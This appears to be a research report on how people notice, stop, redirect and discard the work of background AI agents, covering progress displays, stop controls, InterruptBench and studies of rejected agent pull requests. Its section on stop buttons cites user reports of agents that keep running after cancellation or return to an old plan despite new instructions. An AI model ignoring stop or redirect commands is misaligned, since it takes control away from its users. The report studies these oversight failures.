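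The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and main control. The label fades to partly transparent after three seconds without activity. Questions from the agent also appear at the edge and stay until the user reads or dismisses them.

This design could make noticing and acting easier, since the control sits next to the status. It would help less with judgment, because a status of running, waiting or complete would not show that a research tool was reading manifestos from the wrong year. *Calm Agent* gives the examples of playing music, showing clocks, counting a project's stars on GitHub and comparing share prices, tasks where the user can often see or hear a mistake immediately. Jin and colleagues report no user test, so nobody yet knows whether the display helps even with these.

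### How long users take to reply

The Copilot data provide some evidence on how quickly people return to an agent, though they come from interactive sessions rather than background runs. They cover 3.2 million users in the United States and about 13.5 million sessions in two of Microsoft's code editors. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes.

Liu and colleagues measured idle time to learn when a service could free up computing resources. When a gap included the end of a turn, the median time between calls to the language model was 2.9 minutes, and the 95th percentile was 75 minutes. For the container in which the agent runs its tools, the median gap was 4.1 minutes and the 95th percentile was 90 minutes.

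The paper also gives a median user idle time of 25.2 minutes between turns, and does not reconcile this with the shorter figures. That seems too long for a typical gap, because the median session lasted only 4.2 minutes in total. The figure of 2.9 minutes is probably the better guide.

All these gaps begin after the turn has ended, when there is nothing left to cancel. They end when the user sends the next instruction, not when the user returns. A developer who watches the whole turn and then reads the new code for three minutes would have the same idle time as one who leaves at the start, comes back three minutes after the agent has finished, and replies at once. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly warns about activity logs in general, since a person who does nothing visible may be thinking hard and a busy one may be checking superficially.

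The data also contain no prompts, so a correction looks the same as a new task. The idle times exclude users who never replied, because without a reply there is no gap between turns to measure.

In the figures, several minutes usually pass before an agent gets its next instruction, which is longer than most turns in the sample. A user away for that long during a typical turn would have missed all of it and any chance to stop it.

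### Better cancellations or more checking

The best evidence for more visibility comes from the test of Sidekick, in which thirty participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better overall with Sidekick than when they worked alone or used either of two displays that gave text updates. The improvement came from the spreadsheet task, and their arithmetic did not get worse. Chang and colleagues report that participants were more aware of the agent's state and intervened in time when it made errors.

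The experiment used live runs and gave participants a competing task, so it resembles background work more closely than the studies of finished runs do. But Sidekick combines coloured signals with an automatic pause and a summary for the returning user, so some of the benefit may have come from the pause, which stops a stuck agent even if nobody has noticed the problem.

The controlled study of Magentic-UI supports scepticism, because a better display left people just as likely to miss errors and more confident when they did. Seeing more of an agent's work can also be tiring. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 participants, it helped people notice what they had failed to specify but increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to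 the task.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies involve different kinds of error. Sidekick's colours respond to actions that visibly fail, while the participants who judged finished runs were often looking at wrong answers that the agent had reached by a plausible route. More visibility probably helps people stop agents that are stuck, but there is little reason to expect it to help with plausible mistakes unless the display adds something that the agent's own account lacks. Sidecar's list of decisions and *CURA*'s alarms are two attempts to do this. *CURA* bases its alarms on the agent's behaviour and gave a median of 31 steps' warning, though a user would still have to decide how to respond.

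An experiment to settle the dispute would have to let each cancelled run finish in secret, so that the researchers could see whether the user was right to stop it. Counting cancellations alone would not show this. Suppose 20 runs in every 100 are going wrong. With one display, users stop 10 of the bad runs and 4 of the good ones. With a more detailed display, they stop 14 bad runs and 20 good ones. Cancellations rise from 14 to 34, but the share that were justified falls from 71% to 41%.

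A search found no study of a progress display that measured cancellations as an outcome. Copilot's records contain some of the data such a study would need, because they mark the turns that users cancelled. Liu and colleagues used these marks to help predict how long a session would stay idle, but did not publish the cancellation rate.

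## Stopping a run or changing its instructions midway

A user who spots a mistake during a run can stop the agent or send it new instructions. Neither command undoes what the agent has already done, and either can be delayed. What the user loses depends on the agent's current step, where it has saved its work and what it has changed elsewhere.

### What a stop command does

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. A stop command ends the loop, but it may arrive while a tool is still running.

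According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, stopping a Copilot cloud session ends the job on GitHub's servers in which the agent is working. So any command the agent was running there should end too. Replit's agent builds apps in an online editor. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* says that the stop button interrupts work on the current turn and that the user can then send a new message. Neither company explains what happens to a half-finished action.

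When a user stops a run, GitHub keeps any commits (saved sets of changes) that the agent has already pushed to its branch. Edits it hasn't pushed are probably lost, because the agent works in a temporary environment, but GitHub doesn't state this explicitly. OpenAI's help page for deep research describes how to interrupt a run but not whether the user can keep the findings so far.

Some products let the user continue after stopping. In Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, a paused task waits until the user sends a new prompt, resumes it or deletes it, according to Google's guide *Running Tasks with Jules*. Deletion is permanent, according to Google's *Managing tasks and repos*. The code editor Cursor saves checkpoints. Restoring one returns the files to an earlier state but keeps every message in the conversation, so the agent can start again with the failed attempt still in its context.

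Stopping a run doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside its work environment, such as sending an email or changing a database. Coding agents can leave more of these effects than deep research in ChatGPT, which should leave few because OpenAI lets it read from connected apps but not write to them.

Suppose an agent is renaming a field throughout a company's customer software. When the user stops it, it has pushed changes to four files, edited three more without pushing them, and got halfway through a script that renames the field in a shared test database. The pushed changes remain on the branch, but the other edits are probably lost when the machine shuts down. Only half the database records now use the new name, so her colleagues' tests start to fail. She would have been better off stopping the run before the script started or letting the script finish.

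All this depends on a working stop button, and some users have reported that theirs failed. In *Unable to cancel Codex task*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent got an error message every time they tried to stop it. Users of Cursor's cloud agents reported stop buttons that did nothing in *Agent session won't terminate* and *The cloud agent is stuck*; in the second case, the agents had been frozen for about four hours. In *when i click stop it, does not stop as well*, a user called chaeril described a similar problem with the Codex desktop app, and a reply pointed to an existing bug report about cancelled tasks that kept running. In *Codex "Stop" works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, another user reported that they could halt the current action, but the agent went back to its old plan after receiving new instructions. Only people with a problem write such posts, so the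 posts don't show how often stopping fails.

### How new instructions reach a running agent

Most companies call redirecting a running agent "steering" and distinguish it from queueing, where a message waits until the current turn is over. A queued message that asks for a repair is a follow-up correction, even though the user wrote it before the turn ended.

According to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build products on Copilot, the software holds a steering message until the next request to the model, then adds it to the conversation as a new user message. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the message waits for that call to finish. If the turn ends first, the message moves to the front of the queue and starts the next turn.

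A redirect is therefore slow whenever a single step is slow. In one long turn that Jellyfish described, the agent waited more than three hours for a build and test process. If an agent waited that long in a single tool call, a correction sent in the first minute would take effect three hours later. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes similar limits for developers using the GPT-6 models, where new instructions do not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. Leaving a tool running can be an advantage, since a redirect in the database example would have let the renaming script finish.

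GitHub also warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. For a large change of direction, it suggests aborting the turn and starting over.

### Controls in current products

The table compares the controls that the makers' guides describe. A dash means the guide doesn't mention the control, though the product may still have it.

| Product | Stop | Pause and resume | Queue a message | Redirect |
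|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | – | – | – | Yes, including a change of sources |
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes, keeps pushed commits | – | – | Yes, after the current tool call |
| Jules | By deleting the task | Yes | – | Yes, and the agent may make a new plan |
| Cursor | Yes | For long-term goals, in the command-line version | Yes | Yes, at the next tool call |
| Replit Agent | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, by default |

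Pausing is the least common of these controls, though it suits a user who suspects a mistake but isn't sure. It lets her read the log without losing the run or letting the agent go further in the wrong direction. Google (2025) listed pause, resume and delete buttons for Jules in July of that year. Cursor offers a partial substitute, a side chat where the user can ask questions while the main agent keeps working.

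GitHub charges credits for each steering message, which redirects an agent during a run, and doesn't offer steering for agents from other companies. GitHub's *About agent management* lists Claude and Codex among the agents customers can run on its platform. Someone who launches either of them there has to stop the run or wait for it to finish, although the agent's maker may allow redirects in its own product.

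Queued messages can also go unprocessed when the user leaves. Replit's agent works through them automatically only while the project is open in an editor on a computer or phone, so if a user queues two corrections and closes her laptop, the agent may have made neither by the time she returns.

### Mid-run changes in ChatGPT's deep research

In 2025, a user asked OpenAI's deep research who was likely to form a government after that year's election, but the tool began researching the 2021 election. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Unable to Pause Deep Research When It Goes in the Wrong Direction*, the user complained that the only option was to stop the run and start again.

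Several people who replied couldn't find a way to stop a run. One had watched the tool spend ten minutes on the wrong person. Another had already solved the problem but couldn't use the conversation until the run ended. A third wanted the tool to stop searching and report what it had found so far. Nobody in the thread explains why the first user could stop a run and the others could not.

OpenAI first let users redirect deep research runs midway on 5 November 2025, before the redesign of February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe an "update" button in the sidebar that let users add information to a long query without restarting it or losing progress. In the company's example, a user searching for a bookshelf remembers during the run that her wall is 72 inches wide and that she can't drill into it. Before the update, as TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it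 learns to take feedback* (2025) explained, users had to stop the model, rewrite the query and run it again, which was especially annoying for those with a limited number of prompts.

The redesign added the editable plan and the choice of websites. Users could still add instructions while the tool worked, as Android Central's *ChatGPT goes further with focused 'Deep Research' sources, more apps for users* noted. In the current version, they can also change the tool's permitted sources during a run.

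The person whose run was researching the wrong election could now give the right year and let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to the material already collected about 2021. If it stays in the agent's context, some of it could still end up in the report.

### InterruptBench

Agents often keep relying on old assumptions after receiving new instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind*, published in April 2026, tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a shop's management system, a map and an online shop.

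For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed request and a later message that fixed it. The message supplied a missing detail (an addition), corrected an error (a revision), or dropped an unnecessary condition (a retraction). The researchers checked by hand that the agent needed each message to solve the task. They ran the agent on the flawed request alone, replayed the run, and inserted the message 60% of the way through.

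The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed with the message and, in brackets, without it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
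| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures. They use the definitions in its main text because its appendix captions swap two of the labels.

The new message helped every model with every kind of change. It helped most with revisions, as expected, since an agent that keeps searching for the wrong date will rarely find the right answer. But even the best model failed almost half the tasks after receiving everything it needed.

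In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had already entered a starting point on the map site. The user then asked for the journey to start at Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it updated the starting point and calculated the routes again.

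The experiment can't show how much harm the interruption did. No agent received the full, correct request at the start, so the model may have failed some of the tasks even without an interruption. For the same reason, the results don't show whether a redirect works better or worse than a rerun.

With additions, the average number of actions hardly changed, ranging from one fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. All six models wrote more text, and Haiku's output rose by 44%. With retractions, every model needed fewer actions, and Opus went from about 20 to 12, presumably because it no longer had to satisfy a pointless condition. Successful runs needed little extra effort, which the researchers take as a sign that agents often reuse their earlier work. However, like the previous results, these come from a comparison with an agent still pursuing the flawed request, not with a fresh run on the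 correct one.

The researchers also varied the timing of the message. Opus completed 47% of tasks when it came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came 80% of the way through. The paper reports that weaker models did worse with later messages, but this finding needs checking because the table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical results on every website for three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error.

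In a further test, agents received up to three messages, and Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three. Each message contained something the agent needed, so it was bound to do badly until it had them all. The increase therefore doesn't show that frequent interruptions help.

The simulated users are much more helpful than real ones. They always send a correct and necessary message before the run ends. They don't have to notice the mistake themselves, and they never misread a log or give up. The tasks are also short, with at most 30 calls to the model by default, so the results may not apply to a coding run that lasts an hour. Opus may have had an advantage because it wrote the messages. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

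### What a low cancellation rate can mean

A low cancellation rate may mean that users are satisfied, aren't paying attention or have no stop button, but it may also mean that they fear losing what the agent has done so far. A user complained in *Mid-Process Feedback Mechanism for Codex and Task Execution* that stopping a task often wastes progress. When others couldn't cancel their Codex tasks, one forum member advised them to let the tasks run, because the result wouldn't affect the project and the service would eventually end any task that exceeded the time limit. The log may then show that a run finished normally even though the user had given up on it.

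Usage limits could have a similar effect. Some ChatGPT plans include a fixed number of deep-research tasks per month, and OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether a cancelled task counts. Users who think it does have a reason to let a doubtful run finish, in case part of the report is useful.

Better controls can also lower the cancellation rate even when users catch just as many mistakes. Suppose people launch 100 research tasks and notice that 10 are going wrong. If they can only stop and start again, they cancel 10 runs and launch 10 more, so the log shows 10 cancellations in 110 runs, or 9%. With an update button, they might redirect eight of the runs and cancel only two, which makes two cancellations in 102 runs, or 2%. Users stepped in 10 times in both cases, but anyone who looked only at cancellations would think the tool had improved or people had stopped paying attention.

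The number of redirects depends on product settings. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* explains that the coding agent used to queue messages that users sent during a turn but now delivers them as soon as possible. If a user typed "use the other library" while the agent was working, the old version would have saved the message for the next turn, while the new one treats it as a redirect. Amp's redirect rate would therefore have risen after the change even if users had kept typing the same messages.

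A company could test some of these explanations by changing one control at a time. For example, it could tell a random half of its users that stopping a run saves the partial findings. If those users cancelled more often, fear of losing work had probably kept some users from cancelling runs they didn't want. The log would also have to record every press of the stop button, including those that failed, because a user who gets an error has still tried to cancel.

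## Finished runs whose results are discarded

A user who lets a doubtful run finish can still discard the result. When a coding agent opens a pull request on a public GitHub project, anyone can see whether the owners merged it, closed it or left it open. The discussion and any failed automated tests are also visible. Deep-research tools leave no public record of this kind, so closed pull requests are the best available evidence about discarded agent work.

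Records of which results were merged or discarded show what people decided, which may differ from how well the agent did. Here, a run has failed if its result doesn't do what the user asked. A user may discard a result that worked because a colleague fixed the same bug first, and a maintainer may miss a fault and merge the result of a failed run. A result that nobody has judged yet could be good or bad.

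### What pull requests leave out

Pull request records leave out runs that never led to a pull request, and some products produce more of these runs than others. In 2025, Codex users could look at a result before they opened a pull request, while Copilot opened a draft before it changed any code. Suppose each agent does usable work in 60 of 100 runs. All 100 Copilot runs lead to pull requests, and maintainers merge 60% of them. If Codex users discard 30 of their 40 bad results, they open only 70 pull requests, and maintainers merge 86%. Codex looks much better, although the agents are equally good. Nobody has published how many Codex runs users discard, so the size of the effect is unknown.

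The public record also excludes private projects and research reports. A cloud run whose result the user never opens may leave no pull request. If it does leave one, the pull request looks like any other waiting for review.

The person who closes a pull request may not be the one who launched the run, and the code in a closed pull request isn't always discarded. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that a maintainer closed because a larger one had combined all the related changes. If the larger one included the agent's code, the run's result was used.

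### Merged, closed or still open

Most studies of agent pull requests draw on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Agents created these requests between January and August 2025. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 requests from projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

Ehsani and colleagues counted every request in this subset. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers only those that maintainers had merged or closed. Subtracting its counts from those of Ehsani and colleagues gives the number still open.

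| Agent | Requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 23.7% | 17.2% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 35.3% | 21.7% |
| All | 33,596 | 71.5% | 21.6% | 6.9% |

The open pull requests are the closest match in these data to results left undecided, though some were probably recent and still waiting for a review. Copilot's merge rate is 43% with the open requests included and 55% without them.

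Devin, another autonomous coding agent, has few open pull requests, partly because it can close its own after seven days without activity. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes. Maintainers had merged almost the same share of fixes from Devin (42.9%) and Copilot (42.4%), but 54.0% of Devin's were closed without being merged, compared with 35.8% of Copilot's. Among the closed fixes that the researchers read, 27 of Devin's 50 had been closed for inactivity, compared with two of Copilot's 148.

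An ignored fix was therefore likely to count as rejected if it came from Devin and as open if it came from Copilot. In this report's terms, the user left both undecided. Studies that exclude open requests will understate how acceptable Devin's work was.

### Why reviewers closed 353 requests

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tried to separate agent failures from other reasons for closing a pull request. They took merged and closed pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and kept those with at least one human comment. Maintainers had closed 3,620 of these 9,799 requests (36.9%) without merging them. The researchers then read 353 of the closed requests and sorted them into three groups.

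In 35.7% of these cases, there was a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had a workflow cause, such as a request that was a duplicate, had gone inactive or was only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

These shares give a rough range for how often maintainers closed a request because the agent had failed. The rate is about 13% of all reviewed requests (36.9% × 35.7%) if none of the unexplained closures were due to failure, and about 25% (36.9% × 68.8%) if all of them were. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for each agent.

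| Agent | Reviewed requests | Closed | Clear failure, among closed cases read | No visible reason, among closed cases read | Closed through agent failure, among all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3,989 | 29.0% | 48% | 35% | 14% to 24% |
| Devin | 3,380 | 46.4% | 24% | 31% | 11% to 25% |
| Copilot | 1,429 | 41.3% | 33% | 37% | 14% to 29% |
| Cursor | 788 | 28.6% | 68% | 27% | 19% to 27% |
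| Claude Code | 213 | 39.0% | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | Too few cases |
| All | 9,799 | 36.9% | 36% | 33% | 13% to 25% |

Maintainers closed Devin's requests far more often than Codex's, but the ranges for closures caused by failure are almost the same. Most of the difference could therefore come from workflow causes, which accounted for 45% of Devin's closures and 17% of Codex's. Cursor's range is based on only 22 closed cases.

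All these ranges assume that the shares in the sample hold for the whole set. The sample has nearly the same mix of agents as the 3,620 closed requests, which helps, but sampling error could still move each end of the overall range by about two percentage points. The range also leaves out failures that maintainers merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes that found merging to be a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

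A third of the closures had no visible reason. Peralta and colleagues describe many of these as closed without comments, which is odd because they had supposedly removed every request without a human comment. Their filter may have missed some.

The 36.9% closure rate is also high compared with the wider AIDev subset, where maintainers closed 23.2% of the requests they decided on. The higher star threshold probably explains the difference. The filter for human comments doesn't, since the rate was 38.7% before the researchers applied it. If both figures come from the same version of the dataset, projects with 100 to 499 stars closed only about 15%. Popular projects may be stricter, or people in smaller projects may more often merge changes from their own agents. If maintainers across the wider subset closed requests for the same reasons in the same proportions, closures due to agent failure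 would fall to 8% to 16% of decided requests.

### Why the studies disagree about reasons

Several other teams have read closed pull requests and recorded why each one was not merged. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 and could still open 562. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 closed bug fixes from four agents, leaving out Codex. Alam and colleagues read 326 fixes from all five. Watanabe and colleagues read the 92 closed requests in their separate collection of Claude Code work.

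The next table regroups their categories so that they can be compared. Minor reasons are omitted, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Study | Agent requests read | Fault in the agent's work | Replaced by other work | Inactivity | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | Not separated | Not separated | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 25% | 25% | Not separated | 41% |
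| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 2% | 9% | 8% | 69% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 22% | 8% | 17% | 49% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 39% | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 64% |

The share with a fault ranges from 2% to 39%, largely because the teams treated failed tests differently. Suppose an agent's change fails an automated test and the maintainer closes the request without comment. Peralta and colleagues would call this a failure by the agent. Watanabe and colleagues had no category for failed tests, and Nakashima and colleagues used the same categories, so both would probably record the reason as unknown. Either choice can be wrong, because the maintainer may have closed the request over the failed test or may have lost interest before anyone looked at it.

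In the four studies that counted failed tests, the share with a fault ranges from 22% to 39%. This range is a better estimate than the 2% or 4%, which are low mostly because reviewers rarely write down a technical objection.

The teams also looked for reasons in different places. Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion. Alam and colleagues also examined the code and its history, and followed links to see whether another pull request had solved the problem. They found that maintainers had closed only 4.0% of requests without explanation, and that nobody had reviewed another 4.6%. By contrast, Abujadallah and colleagues could not find a clear reason for 49.3%.

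Differences between the agents are unlikely to explain that gap, because both teams drew on the same pool of 1,497 closed fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Alam and colleagues also included Codex, but without it their share of unexplained closures is still only about 6%. Much of the gap must come from how each team judged the cases. The first two readers in Abujadallah's team disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases, which a third reader then helped to settle.

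Differences in sampling matter too. A random sample as large as Alam and colleagues' should have contained about 104 fixes from Devin, but their breakdown lists only 50. Because Devin closes so many inactive requests, their 9% figure for inactivity is probably too low.

The 41% in Ehsani's row is defined more broadly than the other figures in that column. It covers every request that closed without meaningful human involvement, whether a bot closed it for inactivity or a person closed it silently. The paper says this explains a majority of unmerged requests, but 228 of 562 is less than half.

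*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) separates rejected security changes that were closed without feedback (38.8%) from those closed after inactivity (12.3%). Devin again had the most closures for inactivity, and 56.2% of Codex's rejected changes had no explanation.

### What silence from a reviewer can mean

People often close human pull requests without explanation too. In the comparison by Nakashima and colleagues, 69.0% of rejected agent requests had no stated reason, compared with 62.4% of rejected human ones. With only 109 human requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 17 percentage points, so rejections of agent requests may not go unexplained more often. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a 2022 study in which contributors who had abandoned their pull requests most often blamed a lack of response from the project.

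The silent cases may not resemble the explained ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers had closed most rejected agent requests without commenting on any line of code. Among those with comments, functional failures were the main problem. Reviewers have more reason to comment on code they hope to repair, so the explained cases may contain an unusually large share of technical faults. If so, the true rate of closure due to failure would be below the 25% at the top of Peralta's range. But some reviewers may say nothing because the work is too poor to discuss.

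Some silent closures probably come from users who changed their minds about their own runs. Nakashima and colleagues noticed requests that a contributor had opened and closed on the same day without discussion. These cases are among the most interesting for studying background runs, because the person who discarded the result probably also launched the run. But researchers who filter out unexplained closures will remove many of them.

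### How independent the studies are

Five of the six studies in the table use data from AIDev. Four of those use the same subset of 7,270 closed requests, so their samples may overlap. Similar results from these studies are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results from separate datasets would be.

Watanabe and colleagues collected their own data, also from early 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of other pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. The comparison is useful because the developer and project stay the same, but it covers only the first two months after Claude Code's release.

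None of this evidence covers the agents in use in late 2026. Newer agents should break fewer tests, but users may give them harder tasks, so the closure rate could have risen or fallen. Duplicated work and changed plans depend less on the agent's ability, so if agents have improved, those two causes probably account for a larger share of closures now than in 2025.

### Discarded results that had not failed

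Some closed pull requests do show that the agent failed. Alam and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix mismatched versions of several software modules in Microsoft's CloudShell project. It made repeated changes in response to reviewers' feedback, but the tests kept failing, and a maintainer eventually closed the request.

The evidence is much less clear when other work replaces the agent's. The largest category that Alam and colleagues found, 22.1% of the closed fixes, was fixes for problems that another pull request had already solved. One agent had fixed an error in how a program converted data to text, but maintainers merged a broader improvement that also solved it. The agent's fix may have worked well, but it may also have been worse than the alternative, which would make its closure partly a judgment of quality. A label such as "superseded" doesn't show whether quality played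 a part.

Replacement is common with human work too. In the sample by Nakashima and colleagues, replacement accounted for 15.6% of rejected human requests and 9.2% of rejected agent requests. Agents may add to the problem when several people assign them the same issue, or when one person launches parallel attempts at it.

Users sometimes run an agent as an experiment, planning from the start to discard the result. One developer closed a request explaining that it was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Such a run succeeds if the developer learns what they wanted to know, even if the code is terrible. Experiments made up 2.9% of rejected agent requests in the same study and 0.9% of rejected human requests. Watanabe and colleagues found that 5.4% of closed Claude Code requests existed only to trigger automated checks.

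Priorities can also change while a result waits for review. Alam and colleagues attribute 8.0% of closures to issues that had become unimportant or obsolete. In one case, an agent proposed a fix for data that a program was failing to save, but later changes elsewhere in the code had made the fix unnecessary. The closure doesn't show that the agent's work was poor, but the user might have avoided the run by checking whether anyone still needed the fix.

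A run can also fail and leave nothing to discard. Abujadallah and colleagues attribute 7.5% of the rejected fixes they studied to problems with the agent itself, such as a lost session. Some of these were requests that contained no code. Someone eventually closed them, but the runs had ended in an error, without a finished result.

In Peralta's sample, 64% of closed requests had a workflow cause or no visible reason for closing, so the evidence doesn't show that they failed. A workflow cause doesn't show that the code worked either, because a duplicate can also be broken. These studies infer failure from the record around each request. To measure it properly, researchers would have to run the closed changes and check whether they solved the original problem, preferably without knowing what the maintainers had decided.

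### Agent-written code that users delete

Pull requests also give little information about results that users partly discard. Baumann and colleagues measured this in SWE-chat by comparing the lines an agent wrote with those in the developer's next commit. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit and users deleted 29.8%. The agent itself had rewritten most of the remaining 10.8%.

In a check of 100 deletions, 92 involved material that did not reappear in the commit in any form. In four, the material came back with small changes, and in another four it resembled something the developer kept.

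These figures count lines of code, so they don't show what share of runs users discard. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines in each of ten runs. If the user deletes 40 lines from each result, 60% of the code survives and she has discarded no runs. If she keeps six results whole and discards the other four, 60% of the code still survives, but she has discarded 40% of the runs.

In sessions where the agent wrote almost all the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the agent and the developer both contributed. A user who commits everything without reading it would have a survival rate of 100%, so, as the researchers point out, the higher figure could mean better code or less careful checking.

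The overall figure is probably too high as a measure of useful work. It covers only sessions that the researchers could link clearly to a commit, and it excludes those where the developer wrote all the committed code. In some of the excluded sessions, the agent may only have answered questions, but in others the developer may have deleted everything the agent wrote.

Some sessions are missing from SWE-chat because developers abandoned them completely. Including them would lower both the code survival rate and the average success rating. If a fifth of all agent-written lines came from such sessions, the survival rate would be about 48% instead of 59.4%.

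The survival rate was 44.3% in the April 2026 version of the dataset, so it has risen by about 15 points in five months. Better agents may explain this, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so part of the rise could come from different users and tools.

### Research reports that people ignore or use in part

A brief search found no published figures on how often users reject deep-research reports, leave them unread or use only part of them. The nearest evidence comes from the usage logs of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 250,000 queries from February to August 2025. The logs cover both a tool that lists relevant papers and one that writes a report with citations.

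The report-writing tool takes about two minutes, so its users are more likely to wait for the result than someone who launches a half-hour run. Each report is split into sections that users can open and close, so the researchers can see which ones a user opens. Each section has a one-sentence summary that stays visible when the section is closed. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in 52.4% of reports.

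That is good evidence of partial reading, but not of partial use, since the logs don't show whether users relied on what they read.

About half of the report tool's users (50.5%) went back to an earlier report, typically several hours later. Those reports were probably useful enough to consult again, which is evidence against the idea that people rarely look at finished research. However, the figure is a share of users, not reports, so someone who requested 20 reports, returned to one and ignored the rest would count towards it.

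Users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of reports, so direct feedback is too rare to supply the missing information. Haddad and colleagues instead treat clicks on links to the cited papers as their main sign of success, because users who click are more likely to come back. This measure could miss successful reports, since a user who finds the answer in the text may never need the link.

Errors had a much clearer effect on whether people stayed. Only 10% of first-time users who hit an error ever returned, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked. These return rates don't show how people respond to a report that is complete but wrong, because the logs don't record whether users noticed the mistakes.

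## When finishing a doubtful run costs less than watching it

It can make sense to let a doubtful run finish and discard the result if it turns out badly. The argument has four premises: the user's attention is scarcer than machine time, she can recognise a bad result at the end, rejecting it takes little effort, and the run does no harm in the meantime. If all four are true, a user who checks a run partway through uses her scarcer attention to save machine time.

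### The four premises

Running an agent can be very cheap. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 425 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to fix software problems, which cost $28.44 in total, or about 7 cents each. Watching a run takes up the user's attention, and eight of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they would like to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review the result.

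But the attention a user saves may not be worth much. Of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed, 11 switched to other work while an agent ran, but seven also turned to their phones or social media, which one called "not a good use of time". A user who would otherwise be scrolling loses almost nothing by spending four minutes on a check. A user who returns after leaving must also work out what happened while she was away.

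A finished result may be easier to judge than a half-finished one. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of deep-research runs that differed in one fact about the user. On a scale where 0 means no difference in the expected direction and 1 means a complete one, the final recommendations scored 0.83 and the agents' search requests only 0.15. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers judged requests and reports differently. Still, a user who opens the search log to see whether the agent has remembered her small budget may find much the same searches as a rich user would.

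Even so, people often fail to recognise a bad result at the end. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday life. A user won't discard a bad result that she thinks is good, so this premise is weak for any agent that makes plausible mistakes.

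The time it takes to reject a result is a poor measure of the effort of reviewing it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that maintainers generally dealt with rejected agent pull requests faster than with rejected human ones, but this was elapsed time. The reviewer is also often someone other than the person who launched the run. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The effort is also uneven. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), agent requests tend either to merge instantly or to go through repeated failed revisions, so few reviews may take close to the average time.

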